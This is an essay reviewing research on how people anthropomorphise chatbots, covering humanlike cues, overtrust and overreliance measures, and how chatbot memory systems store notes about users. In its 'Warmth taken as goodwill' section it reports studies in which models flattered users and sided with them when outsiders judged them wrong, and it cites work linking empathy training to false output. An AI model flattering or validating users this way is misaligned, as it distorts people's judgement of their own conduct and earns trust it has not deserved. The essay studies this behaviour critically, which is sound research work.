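In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. The researchers had instructed the chatbot not to claim human characteristics. Afterward, they asked participants what, if anything, had made it feel human or not human. The most common answers concerned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot took the user's perspective (24%) and the speed of its replies (23%). About 6% mentioned empathy, and fewer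 than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or warmth. People don't always know what has influenced them, so these figures don't show which cues had the most effect. But they do suggest that a chatbot can seem human without claiming to have feelings.

Xiao and colleagues object to treating humanlike cues only as hazards, noting that humanlike systems have helped with medical consultations and student training exercises. They want designers to match the strength of the cues to the system's competence. This is sensible for a product that does one thing, but much harder for a general chatbot, whose competence varies from one question to the next while its name and manner stay the same.

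### Counting cues over a conversation

Most tests of chatbots examine a single reply. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, developed a method called AnthroBench that covers five turns, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's reply. It looks for 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, which includes empathy and validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions). The procedure has four steps:

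1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A language model adapted each one to eight scenarios, including planning a trip and recovering from burnout, which produced 960 openings.
2. Another language model, instructed to play a human user, sends each opening to the chatbot under test and keeps the conversation going for five turns. This gives 4,800 replies per chatbot.
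3. Three "judge" models from different companies label every reply for 13 of the behaviours. Each judge answers yes or no three times, and its majority answer stands. A behaviour counts as present if at least two judges say yes. A simple word count finds the fourteenth behaviour, the use of first-person pronouns.
4. The share of replies that contain each behaviour becomes the chatbot's profile.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large for humanlike behaviour. All four had similar profiles, in which relationship-building was the most frequent category, followed by first-person pronouns. Validation and first-person pronouns each appeared in more than half of every chatbot's replies. Humanlike behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Developers have since replaced these mid-2024 models several times, so the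 scores are out of date, but the code is public and anyone can run the test on a newer chatbot.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply. This is a good argument against one-reply tests, which would have missed them, but weaker evidence that humanlike behaviour builds up as people talk. If a rare behaviour were equally likely in each of the five replies, about 80% of its first appearances would still come after the first reply. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that humanlike behaviour was more likely in replies that followed another humanlike reply. The chatbot may have been continuing a pattern already in its input, but the topic could also explain this, since a conversation about loneliness invites warmth throughout.

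The labels are also less reliable than their number suggests. The researchers had 37 people label a sample of 924 exchanges, with three people labelling each one. The judge models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but people often disagreed about some behaviours. On whether a reply showed empathy, two people gave the same answer only 56% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.11 for empathy and 0.62 for claims of a personal history. All four relationship-building behaviours, the most frequent category in the profiles, scored below 0.3. Alpha tends to be low for behaviours that are very rare or very common, which explains part of the low scores.

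### Scoring humanlike language

Researchers can also score a text without a list of behaviours. AnthroScore measures how far a writer describes something as if it were human. Suppose a user writes, "The chatbot gave me good advice." The program hides the words "the chatbot" and has a language model estimate how well different pronouns would fit the gap. The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

AnthroScore = log (probability of "he", "she" or another human pronoun ÷ probability of "it" or another non-human pronoun)

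If the human pronouns have a probability of 0.4 and the non-human ones 0.1, the ratio is 4 and the score is positive. Equal probabilities give a score of zero. The score depends heavily on the verbs, because verbs for actions such as giving advice usually have human subjects. A user who knows that a chatbot is software can therefore get a high score by describing it in ordinary English.

HumT, which Xiao and colleagues mention alongside AnthroScore, measures how human a chatbot's language sounds. It compares how probable a text is when attributed to "he" or "she" with how probable it is when attributed to "it". A high score means that the text sounds like a person, but HumT does not measure how users perceive it.

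### Experiments that change the cues

To show that cues cause beliefs, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots, because a catalogue or a score can't establish cause.

To check their method, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,101 adults, who each talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Instructions made one version produce many of the 14 behaviours and the other produce few. Participants then rated how humanlike the chatbot seemed on a standard questionnaire, giving the first version an average of 4.0 out of 5 and the second 3.25. A randomly chosen participant from the first group would have given a higher rating than one from the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

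Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, which the researchers scored with AnthroScore. In the typical description from the group with the more humanlike chatbot, human pronouns were four times as likely as non-human ones, compared with three times as likely in the other group. The statistical evidence for this difference between the groups was weaker than for the first. The experiment shows that the behaviours together make a chatbot seem more human to real people, but it can't show which of them matter, because they all changed at once.

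In a second study, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues separated the cues into two sets. The design set included a human name, a human emoji instead of a robot, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The social set included warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions. Each participant used a chatbot with one set, both or neither. Compared with the chatbot that had neither, the design set raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was by 0.20 on a five-point scale, the social set by 0.18, and both together by 0.39, so the effects seem to add up. A typing delay was only one part of the design set, so its own effect is still unknown.

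Neither set significantly changed how conscious, intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed. A name and a friendly tone made it seem more humanlike to participants, which is easily confused with seeming more conscious. Perhaps people judge consciousness on other grounds, or they may already have rated the plain chatbot so highly that the cues could add little. The combined changes clearly affected "humanlike" ratings in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The effects of such changes on trust differed even more between countries.

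People encounter some cues before they open a chatbot. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 470 people watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the others that language models can have intentions and remember things. A second study with 604 people gave the same result. The experiment varied only the video, not the software, so an advertisement or a news story could plausibly have a similar effect. This is more direct evidence about beliefs in a chatbot's intentions than the experiments on names and tone provide.

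### Differences between people

Researchers can't randomly assign people's loneliness, age or nationality, so studies of these differences can show who tends to see a mind in a chatbot, but not why.

In a study by Mara and colleagues, presented in 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, laypeople and AI experts read excerpts from realistic conversations with a language model. Human-IST, a co-author's research institute, summarises the results in *Paper accepted at the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2026). In both groups, people who knew more about AI anthropomorphised the model less, and knowledge predicted this better than personality traits did. Laypeople who saw the model as more human were also keener to use it, whereas experts who did so tended to feel uncomfortable.

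Teaching people about AI may make them see less of a mind in it, but the study didn't test this. People who already think of chatbots as machines may instead be more inclined to learn how they work. Experience with chatbots is not a substitute for knowledge, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference between heavy and light users of AI.

What people believe and want before they start also matters. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) measured 29 characteristics of its participants on the first day and tested which best predicted how much they anthropomorphised a companion chatbot over the next three weeks. Four predictors appeared in both of its statistical models: the desire to connect socially, the belief that AI has agency, and two measures of attitudes to robots. The desire to connect, the only one unrelated to technology,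 corresponds to the wish for company in the three-factor theory. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research in which lonelier people anthropomorphised chatbots more. It adds that a recent experience, such as being rejected, probably matters too, though this is a conjecture.

Ratings of how humanlike a chatbot seems differ widely between countries. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, participants rated GPT-4o on a five-point scale from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike". The average was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan's place in the lower group doesn't fit the common idea that Japanese religious traditions, which attribute spirits to objects, make people more likely to see a person in a machine. The gap could come from culture, or from differences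 in how people in each country use rating scales.

In the same study, humanlike ratings rose with age until roughly the late forties and then fell. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, compared 1,530 American adults from four generations. They varied whether the system spoke aloud and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". Across these versions, the youngest group, aged 18 to 26, consistently anthropomorphised it less. Both studies count against the stereotype that young people are the most easily taken in. Although Cohn and colleagues varied the cues experimentally, their comparison of generations is correlational and can't separate the effect of being young from that of growing up with this technology.

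### How many users think a chatbot is conscious?

In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of participants rated the chatbot they had just used as conscious, 78% as empathetic and 90% as intelligent. The surveys that Peters cites also found that most people attributed consciousness to a chatbot.

The 75% figure counts participants who chose either of the top two points on a five-point scale, which the researchers treated as anthropomorphising. Someone who chose the fourth point may have meant only that the chatbot seemed alert and responsive, so the figure doesn't establish that three quarters of users believe a chatbot has experiences. When participants explained in their own words why the chatbot did or didn't feel human, hardly any mentioned consciousness. This suggests that they weren't thinking mainly about consciousness until the questionnaire mentioned it, but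 it doesn't show that they thought the chatbot lacked it, because the question was about humanlikeness.

Another questionnaire found almost the opposite. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people recruited online whether chatbots have a mind of their own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and emotions. The average answer was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. In about 66% of the explanations for these ratings, participants said that chatbots lack human qualities, and in 3% they described them as humanlike. Most participants knew chatbots well, and the question put consciousness next to free will and emotions, which may have made people more cautious. Results differ so much between questionnaires that no single percentage is a safe estimate of how many users hold the belief.

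The same participants gave higher ratings, averaging 3.8, to another set of capacities, which included remembering, thinking, making plans and telling right from wrong. So people who reject the idea of a conscious chatbot may still be fairly willing to say that it plans or remembers.

### Whom do people hold responsible?

An apology normally implies that the speaker did something wrong and regrets it. Chatbots often output apologies, so it is useful to know whether people think they come from something that could be at fault. Ashktorab and colleagues showed participants three exchanges in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user, Alice, pointed it out. In the first, the chatbot cited an article that didn't exist. In the second, it gave the wrong time for a booking. In the third, Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching,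 and she asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

The researchers also asked how much control and responsibility chatbots have for their own decisions and actions. The average rating was low, at 2.5 out of 7. To explain their ratings, 39% of participants described chatbots as code that only does what it is programmed to do. Another 31% pointed to people, including developers, companies and users. One wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible." About 30% said that a machine without consciousness or emotions can't be morally accountable. These answers somewhat ease the worry, raised by Weidinger and colleagues, that users will blame a chatbot for its developers' decisions. But the participants were thinking calmly about somebody else's problem, and a user who has lost money or feels betrayed might answer differently.

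Most participants had denied that a chatbot could be responsible for anything, but they judged its apologies by a standard that people use for one another. For each mistake, they compared three apologies in pairs: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the error, and one that acknowledged its effect on Alice. They preferred explanations overall. After the sexist career advice, however, they preferred the apology that acknowledged the harm, and some thought that blaming the training data was an excuse.

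Participants who credited chatbots with less agency were more likely to choose an empathic apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that warmth may make up for the mind these people think is missing. Whatever the reason, a user's preference for kind words from a chatbot is poor evidence that the user sees any intention behind them.

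## Does seeing a mind lead to overtrust?

A user can see a mind in a chatbot without trusting it too much. To find out whether she overtrusts it, researchers need to know how often the chatbot is right, how often she expects it to be right and what she does with its answers. Many studies of humanlike chatbots measure only how much people say they trust the chatbot.

### Calculating overtrust and overreliance

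Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user accepts 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Chatbot is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Her acceptance rate is 91%. Her overreliance is the share of wrong answers she accepts, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Underreliance, the opposite fault, is the share of right answers she rejects, 4 out of 80, or 5%. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many of the accepted answers were wrong. Another user might also accept 91 answers, all 80 right ones and 11 wrong ones, and his overreliance would be only 55%.

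Overtrust concerns what a user expects, so it has to be measured separately from how many wrong answers she accepts. If a chatbot gets 80 answers in 100 right and she expects 95, she overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. A user who correctly expects 80 has calibrated trust, but may still accept 15 of the 20 wrong answers because she can't tell which ones are wrong.

If a user rates her trust in a chatbot as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, we can't compare that rating with the chatbot's accuracy, because no point on the scale stands for a particular rate of correct answers. A 6 might suit a chatbot that is right 98% of the time and be far too high for one that is right 60% of the time. Comparing groups helps a little, because it can show that trust changes while the software stays the same. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave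 people different beliefs about the same chatbot before they used it, and found that these beliefs could raise how trustworthy and effective it seemed. This doesn't show that the higher ratings were too high, since the people who gave lower ratings may have trusted the chatbot too little.

Overtrust also depends on the model. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know an answer. Its report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in the AA-Omniscience test. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives a figure of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose each model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100. Of the other 30, Astra would answer about 18 wrongly and Argon about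 one, and they would decline the rest. About 80% of the answers Astra gave would then be right, compared with about 99% for Argon. A user who expected 95% accuracy from both would overtrust Astra by 15 points and trust Argon slightly too little.

### Three possible routes

Researchers have suggested several reasons why a humanlike chatbot might attract more trust than it deserves. Most of them fit one of three routes:

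- Human-likeness taken as competence: the chatbot seems like a person, so the user expects it to know what a person who talked that way would know.
- Warmth taken as goodwill: the chatbot seems kind, so the user assumes that its advice is for her good.
- Fluent confidence taken as accuracy: the answer is well written and free of doubt, so the user assumes that it is true.

A user needn't see a mind in the chatbot to follow the last route, since people also tend to believe a well-written leaflet.

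### Human-likeness taken as competence

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested human-likeness in financial advice, where misplaced trust can cost money. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser came in eight versions, which combined three cues: a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot number, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. After receiving a recommendation, participants rated how humanlike the adviser seemed, how much they trusted its competence and, separately, its care for them, and how risky it would be to follow the advice.

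The cues had small effects on how humanlike the adviser seemed. On a seven-point scale, the friendly style raised the rating by 0.29 and the photo by 0.20, while the name made almost no difference. No cue or combination of cues significantly changed trust in the adviser's competence or trust in its care. But people who found the adviser more humanlike trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its care.

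Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues raise trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem more humanlike. The data fit this account but don't establish it. The researchers assigned the cues at random, but they couldn't assign the impression of human-likeness, and participants rated human-likeness and trust in the same sitting. Someone who liked the adviser may have rated it highly on both.

The lack of a direct effect is only weak evidence that human-likeness doesn't cause trust. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.22 extra points of trust in the adviser's competence. If human-likeness caused that trust, the friendly style would have added only about 0.06 points, too little for even an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The experiment does suggest that a name, a photo and a friendly tone do not raise trust much.

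People who trusted the adviser's competence saw less risk in following the advice, but human-likeness was weakly correlated with seeing more risk. Because nobody invested any money and the advice had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether anyone trusted the adviser too much.

Speech may have a clearer effect than names and pictures. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues had 2,165 American adults use a simulated language model that answered in text alone or in text and speech, and that called itself either "I" or "the system". Speech made it seem more humanlike. Cohn and colleagues varied the same cues in their later comparison of generations. According to a summary from Google Research, speech again made the system seem more humanlike, and also more accurate, while "I" had no consistent effect. Reading an answer aloud doesn't make it truer, so this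 is good evidence that a cue can raise trust without raising reliability. It is less clear that human-likeness was the reason, because a voice can also make an answer easier to follow or sound more confident.

Human-likeness and trust also go together in surveys. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) compared 113 Americans who used both ChatGPT and Google every day with 60 who used Google every day but ChatGPT less often. On five-point scales, the daily ChatGPT users rated it 4.0 on average for human-like qualities and 4.3 for trustworthiness, while the others rated it 3.0 and 3.5. The daily ChatGPT users were also more willing to prefer it for being humanlike "despite incorrect or misleading information" (average agreement 3.5, against 2.7 for the others).

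This last result may be nearly the opposite of overtrust, because someone who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes and uses it anyway may have an accurate view of its reliability and care more about something else. Daily users also agreed about as strongly when the reason was that ChatGPT was easier to use or more conversational, so human-likeness didn't stand out as a reason. A survey also can't show whether seeing ChatGPT as humanlike led people to trust it, since getting good answers every day might lead people both to trust it and to feel that they know it.

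A smaller study has a similar problem. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders, and participants reported that they trusted it more and that it seemed more human-like. But having control over software is a reason to trust it even if it seems no more human.

### Warmth taken as goodwill

Chatbots often speak kindly and take the user's side in the same reply, so an experiment has to separate the two to find out which one people respond to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study of sycophancy, which means excessive agreement with users or flattery of them.

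The researchers first found that eleven models available in 2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may have changed.

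Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In each, some participants received replies that approved of their side in a dispute and others received replies that disapproved. The last two columns show how much higher or lower the group that received approval scored than the other group on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | What participants did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
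|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 804 | Imagined being in a dispute and read a warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Source | 801 | Did the same, with a reply labelled as coming from an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat | 800 | Discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot over eight turns | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval also increased trust. In the tone and live-chat experiments, participants who received it rated their trust in the chatbot's performance 6 to 8% higher and their moral trust in it 6 to 9% higher. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that the moral trust scale asked, among other things, whether the chatbot was considerate and genuine and had goodwill. So approval made the chatbot seem better intentioned, but it raised ratings of how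 capable and dependable the chatbot was by about as much. That looks more like a general good impression than a particular belief about the chatbot's motives.

A warm tone had much less effect. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite replies in the manner of a close friend while keeping the content the same. The friendly versions did not significantly affect whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Tone affected trust only slightly, with approval raising moral trust less when the reply was also warm. People responded mainly to being told they were right, whether the tone was warm or cold.

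The comparison may overstate how much flattery increases trust. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in trust could therefore come from people trusting a chatbot less because it condemned them. They did not include a neutral version because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

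The experiments also can't provide a strict overreliance rate, because a quarrel has no verifiably correct answer. The tone and source experiments come closest, since they used Reddit disputes in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants who accepted the approving reply were therefore moving away from the view of most outsiders. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the right. Its results show that a chatbot can influence how people judge their own lives, but some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

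Warmth may also contribute to overtrust by making the chatbot less reliable. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on chatbots and mental health, cites a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to output false information and to validate users' mistaken beliefs. A user whose trust stays the same may then overtrust the chatbot, even though its warmth has had no effect on her.

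### Fluent confidence taken as accuracy

People usually express less confidence when they know less, so a colleague's certainty gives others some reason to believe her. Dohnány and colleagues point out that a chatbot's confidence is not a reliable clue, because chatbots produce fluent and confident text whether or not the information is correct. Chatbots are trained to favour plausible continuations, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one.

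Gulati and Oliver connect trust in fluent chatbots with the halo effect, in which someone who notices one good quality, such as politeness or clear writing, assumes there are others. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper, cites research in which people took fluent output as a sign of understanding even when the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise.

Fluency is a convincing explanation for overreliance, but it has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. The experiments on cues and flattery did not vary fluency by itself. Fluency could explain the effect of speech on perceived accuracy at least as well as human-likeness could. To test whether fluency causes overreliance, researchers could give two groups the same answers, some of them wrong, written in smooth, confident prose for one group and clumsy, hesitant prose for the other. If it does, the group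 with the smooth prose should accept more of the wrong answers.

People can also follow a chatbot's advice when there is almost no language in it to admire, as an experiment on country populations shows.

### Perceived intelligence and perceived consciousness

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured how people used advice as well as what they said about it. In mid-2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw only the name of a country, which they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so the researchers knew exactly how accurate it was. It was right about 62% of the time, almost the same as the participants' first answers.

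The advice disagreed with the participant's answer in 39% of cases, and participants then switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%. Because each question had only two possible answers, these averages allow a rough estimate of overreliance. About half of the conflicting advice must have been wrong, and participants followed it about 57% of the time when it was wrong and 60% when it was right, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad.

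Expecting ChatGPT to know about populations was reasonable, and the real chatbot would probably have given much better advice. The participants trusted the advice they received too much, even if the same level of trust would have been appropriate for the real ChatGPT.

Participants also rated, on scales from 1 to 100, how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. The states formed two groups, which the researchers called intelligence (including knowing, reasoning, planning and memory) and experience (including happiness, fear and guilt). These groups resemble the agency and experience that Gray and colleagues found, though the experiment used its own list of states. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

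People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not switch to its advice more often, as they should have if seeing a conscious mind made people defer to a chatbot. The correlation was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Ratings of ChatGPT's capacity for experience had a weak negative relationship with taking its advice, while ratings of its intelligence had a clear positive one. Among people who credited it with almost no feelings, each extra ten points for intelligence went with about three percentage points more switching.

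This is the best evidence available here against the idea that users believe a chatbot simply because they see it as a person. It suggests that trust depends on the kind of mind they see. Thinking that a chatbot knows a great deal gives a user a reason to take its advice about Germany, but thinking that it feels happy does not. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users may even regard an emotional machine as biased or unpredictable.

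The experiment also found that people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but didn't follow it more. A questionnaire alone would have wrongly suggested that they did, which is a reason for caution about Reani and colleagues' correlations, since these come entirely from ratings. Ratings still have some value, because trust in ChatGPT's advice on this particular task correlated at 0.58 with how often people switched.

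The researchers measured beliefs about ChatGPT's mind but did not change them, so something else, such as general enthusiasm for technology, could explain why people both rated its intelligence highly and were ready to switch. The questions were also factual, and Colombatto and colleagues accept that a chatbot's perceived capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice on relationships or mental health. Results from a quiz about populations may therefore not apply to Marta, who gives weight to the chatbot's view of her husband because it seems to understand her marriage.

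Dohnány and colleagues think that emotional closeness to a chatbot can strengthen false beliefs, particularly in people with mental health problems. But they acknowledge, citing this experiment, that there is limited direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier to persuade. They add that as chatbots become common, they may influence most people more by seeming impartial and well informed than by seeming like companions.

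The source experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this for personal advice too. Approval had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Some participants called the flattering chatbot "fair" or "honest", although it had only taken their side. A user can make that mistake while thinking of the chatbot as a machine, and may even make it for that reason if she assumes that machines are impartial.

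### What corrects overtrust?

Telling people that they are reading a machine's words does not seem to make those words less influential. When Cheng and colleagues labelled identical replies as coming from an AI or a person, participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies as lower in quality, but the replies changed their view of the dispute just as much.

Making the wording less humanlike has also had disappointing results. The machine-like style did not weaken the effect of approval. In Cohn and colleagues' study, replacing "I" with "the system" did not consistently change how accurate participants thought the information was. Leaving out speech did lower perceived accuracy, but that reduces trust in right answers as well as wrong ones, so by itself it isn't evidence of better calibration.

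Expressed uncertainty is more promising in principle, because it can direct attention to particular answers. How much it helps depends on whether the chatbot expresses doubt about the answers that are wrong. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example, whose user accepted 15 of 20 wrong answers, now adds "I'm not sure" to 20 of its 100 answers. The user sets those 20 aside to check and treats the rest as before. If 12 of the doubtful answers are wrong, she accepts only six wrong answers, and her overreliance falls from 75% to 30%. If the chatbot expresses doubt at random, only about four of the doubtful answers are wrong, so her overreliance falls only to 60%, and she checks 16 right answers unnecessarily.

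Dohnány and colleagues warn that how confident a chatbot sounds may depend more on consistency with its earlier output, or on pushback from the user, than on accuracy. If so, some real chatbots may be closer to the random case. Reani and colleagues recommend that financial chatbots give their sources and state how uncertain each recommendation is, but they did not test whether this helps. If a model instead declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge, the user doesn't have to spot a wrong answer.

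Knowledge of the subject offers some protection. In the financial experiment, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.25 points more trust in the adviser's competence among people who said they knew little about finance, and 0.17 points more among those who said they knew a lot. The difference is modest, and people judged their own knowledge.

Experience with a chatbot's mistakes could also help, but only if users find out about them. Participants in the population quiz took slightly more advice in the second half than in the first, and those who received worse advice didn't take significantly less of it. This doesn't show that people ignore mistakes they know about, because the procedure gave participants feedback only on whether they remembered ChatGPT's last choice, not on the correct answers. Many everyday users are in the same position, such as someone who asks a chatbot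 for a historical date and never checks it.

A correction that works may still be unpopular. Gulati and Oliver argue that being open about errors and limits could make people trust a chatbot less, even one that deserves it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the chatbot that approved of them, and developers train models partly on what users like.

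## What do people think a chatbot remembers?

A user can know roughly how often a chatbot is right and still be wrong about what it remembers about her. She can't easily check what it remembers, because earlier text can reach the model by four routes and companies keep changing how they combine those routes.

### How old text reaches the model

The simplest route is the running conversation, which the model receives again with each new message until the session ends.

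Saved notes last longer. While the user chats, the model outputs a short line such as "User is vegetarian", which the software keeps for later sessions. A summary covers more. In the background, a program has a model write a general account of the user from many old conversations and revise it as new ones come in. The model can lose details each time it writes or revises the account.

Retrieval leaves the old text as it is and searches it when needed. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, describe a system of this kind that they built for Kim, a robot head whose speech comes from a language model. The software turns each stored text into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's new message, finds the closest stored texts and scores them:

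score = 50 × similarity + strength

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Strength is higher for memories that are recent, often retrieved or strongly emotional. The texts with the highest scores go into the model's input.

Suppose the store contains "likes lemon cake" from yesterday and "is allergic to nuts" from 30 days ago. Neither text carries emotion or has been retrieved before. The user asks for a cake recipe. If the texts' similarities to the request are 0.6 and 0.35, the lemon cake scores about 34 and the allergy 17.5. When there is room for only a few texts, the system can select notes about baking instead of the allergy, and the model then writes a recipe without taking the allergy into account.

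### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The best-known chatbots combine these routes. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, the memory consisted of notes that the model saved only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming" that draws on the user's chat history. The 2026 version builds on this process and gives users a summary they can read and correct.

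The table below is based on help pages from OpenAI (*Memory in ChatGPT*), Anthropic (*Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*) and Google (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and a page about connected apps). Some features depend on the user's country and subscription.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and summaries | A summary that the software keeps updating, or the older list of saved notes | Notes arranged by topic, which the software saves during chats | Facts that the user asks it to save |
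| Old chats | The software looks for relevant ones when they seem likely to help | The software can search them on paid plans | The software can draw on them |
| Other sources | Custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Tasks in Claude Cowork, a related product | Instructions and connected apps, including Gmail, Photos and YouTube |
| What can remain after the user deletes a chat | A saved note made from it | Notes made from it | The same information in other chats or connected apps |

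Users can't fully check what these systems store. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory doesn't keep every detail, that its memory summary may leave out things ChatGPT can still use, and that the list of sources under a reply may be incomplete. Google warns that Gemini sometimes shows the label "Your saved info" by mistake.

The rules also change. Claude's older memory was a summary that the software revised every 24 hours, and deleting a conversation removed it from the summary. In the current version, notes stay until the user deletes them separately. Someone who learned the old rule may now be wrong about her own privacy.

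ChatGPT's memory has become more dependable, however. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. The score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, so ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of those tests.

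### What ChatGPT stored

A friend who has forgotten the details of a conversation often still knows that it happened, and may say she isn't sure about them. But a chatbot's saved note contains only what the model wrote at the time, which may be incomplete or a guess.

Dash, Wu and colleagues examined notes of this kind in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). Eighty regular ChatGPT users requested their data under European data-protection law and donated it to research. The researchers found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the users.

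Users had asked for very few of the notes. The researchers searched the messages that led to notes for words such as "remember" and "store", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. The search could have missed requests that used other words, but it would have to miss a great many to change this finding.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the contents of the notes. It labelled 28% as containing personal data as European law defines it, such as a name, and 52% as containing psychological information. The psychological information was often not very intimate, since nearly three quarters of those notes recorded a wish, goal or preference. One note described a fear of failure in career decisions, while another recorded that a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas. Health information appeared in the notes of 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's documentation said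 that ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive information unless asked. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels for personal data agreed with the researchers' own in about 74% of checks.

The notes mostly matched what users had said. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of them were "directly grounded" in the user's context, but this figure is easy to misread. It is based on the share of a note's words that also appear in that context, and a long history contains most ordinary words. When each note is compared only with the message that led to it, the figure falls to 47%.

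In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded, but others were deserved. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana and the note read "User likes Nirvana", though the user could have been making a playlist for somebody else. The history also included earlier notes, so a mistake in one note could count as support for the next.

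These figures describe the older saved notes, and the newer summary may do better or worse. A note can also accurately record what the user said but no longer be true. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once asked for dinner in Singapore. Back home in California, the user asks for a takeaway that is still open and gets a list of places in Singapore.

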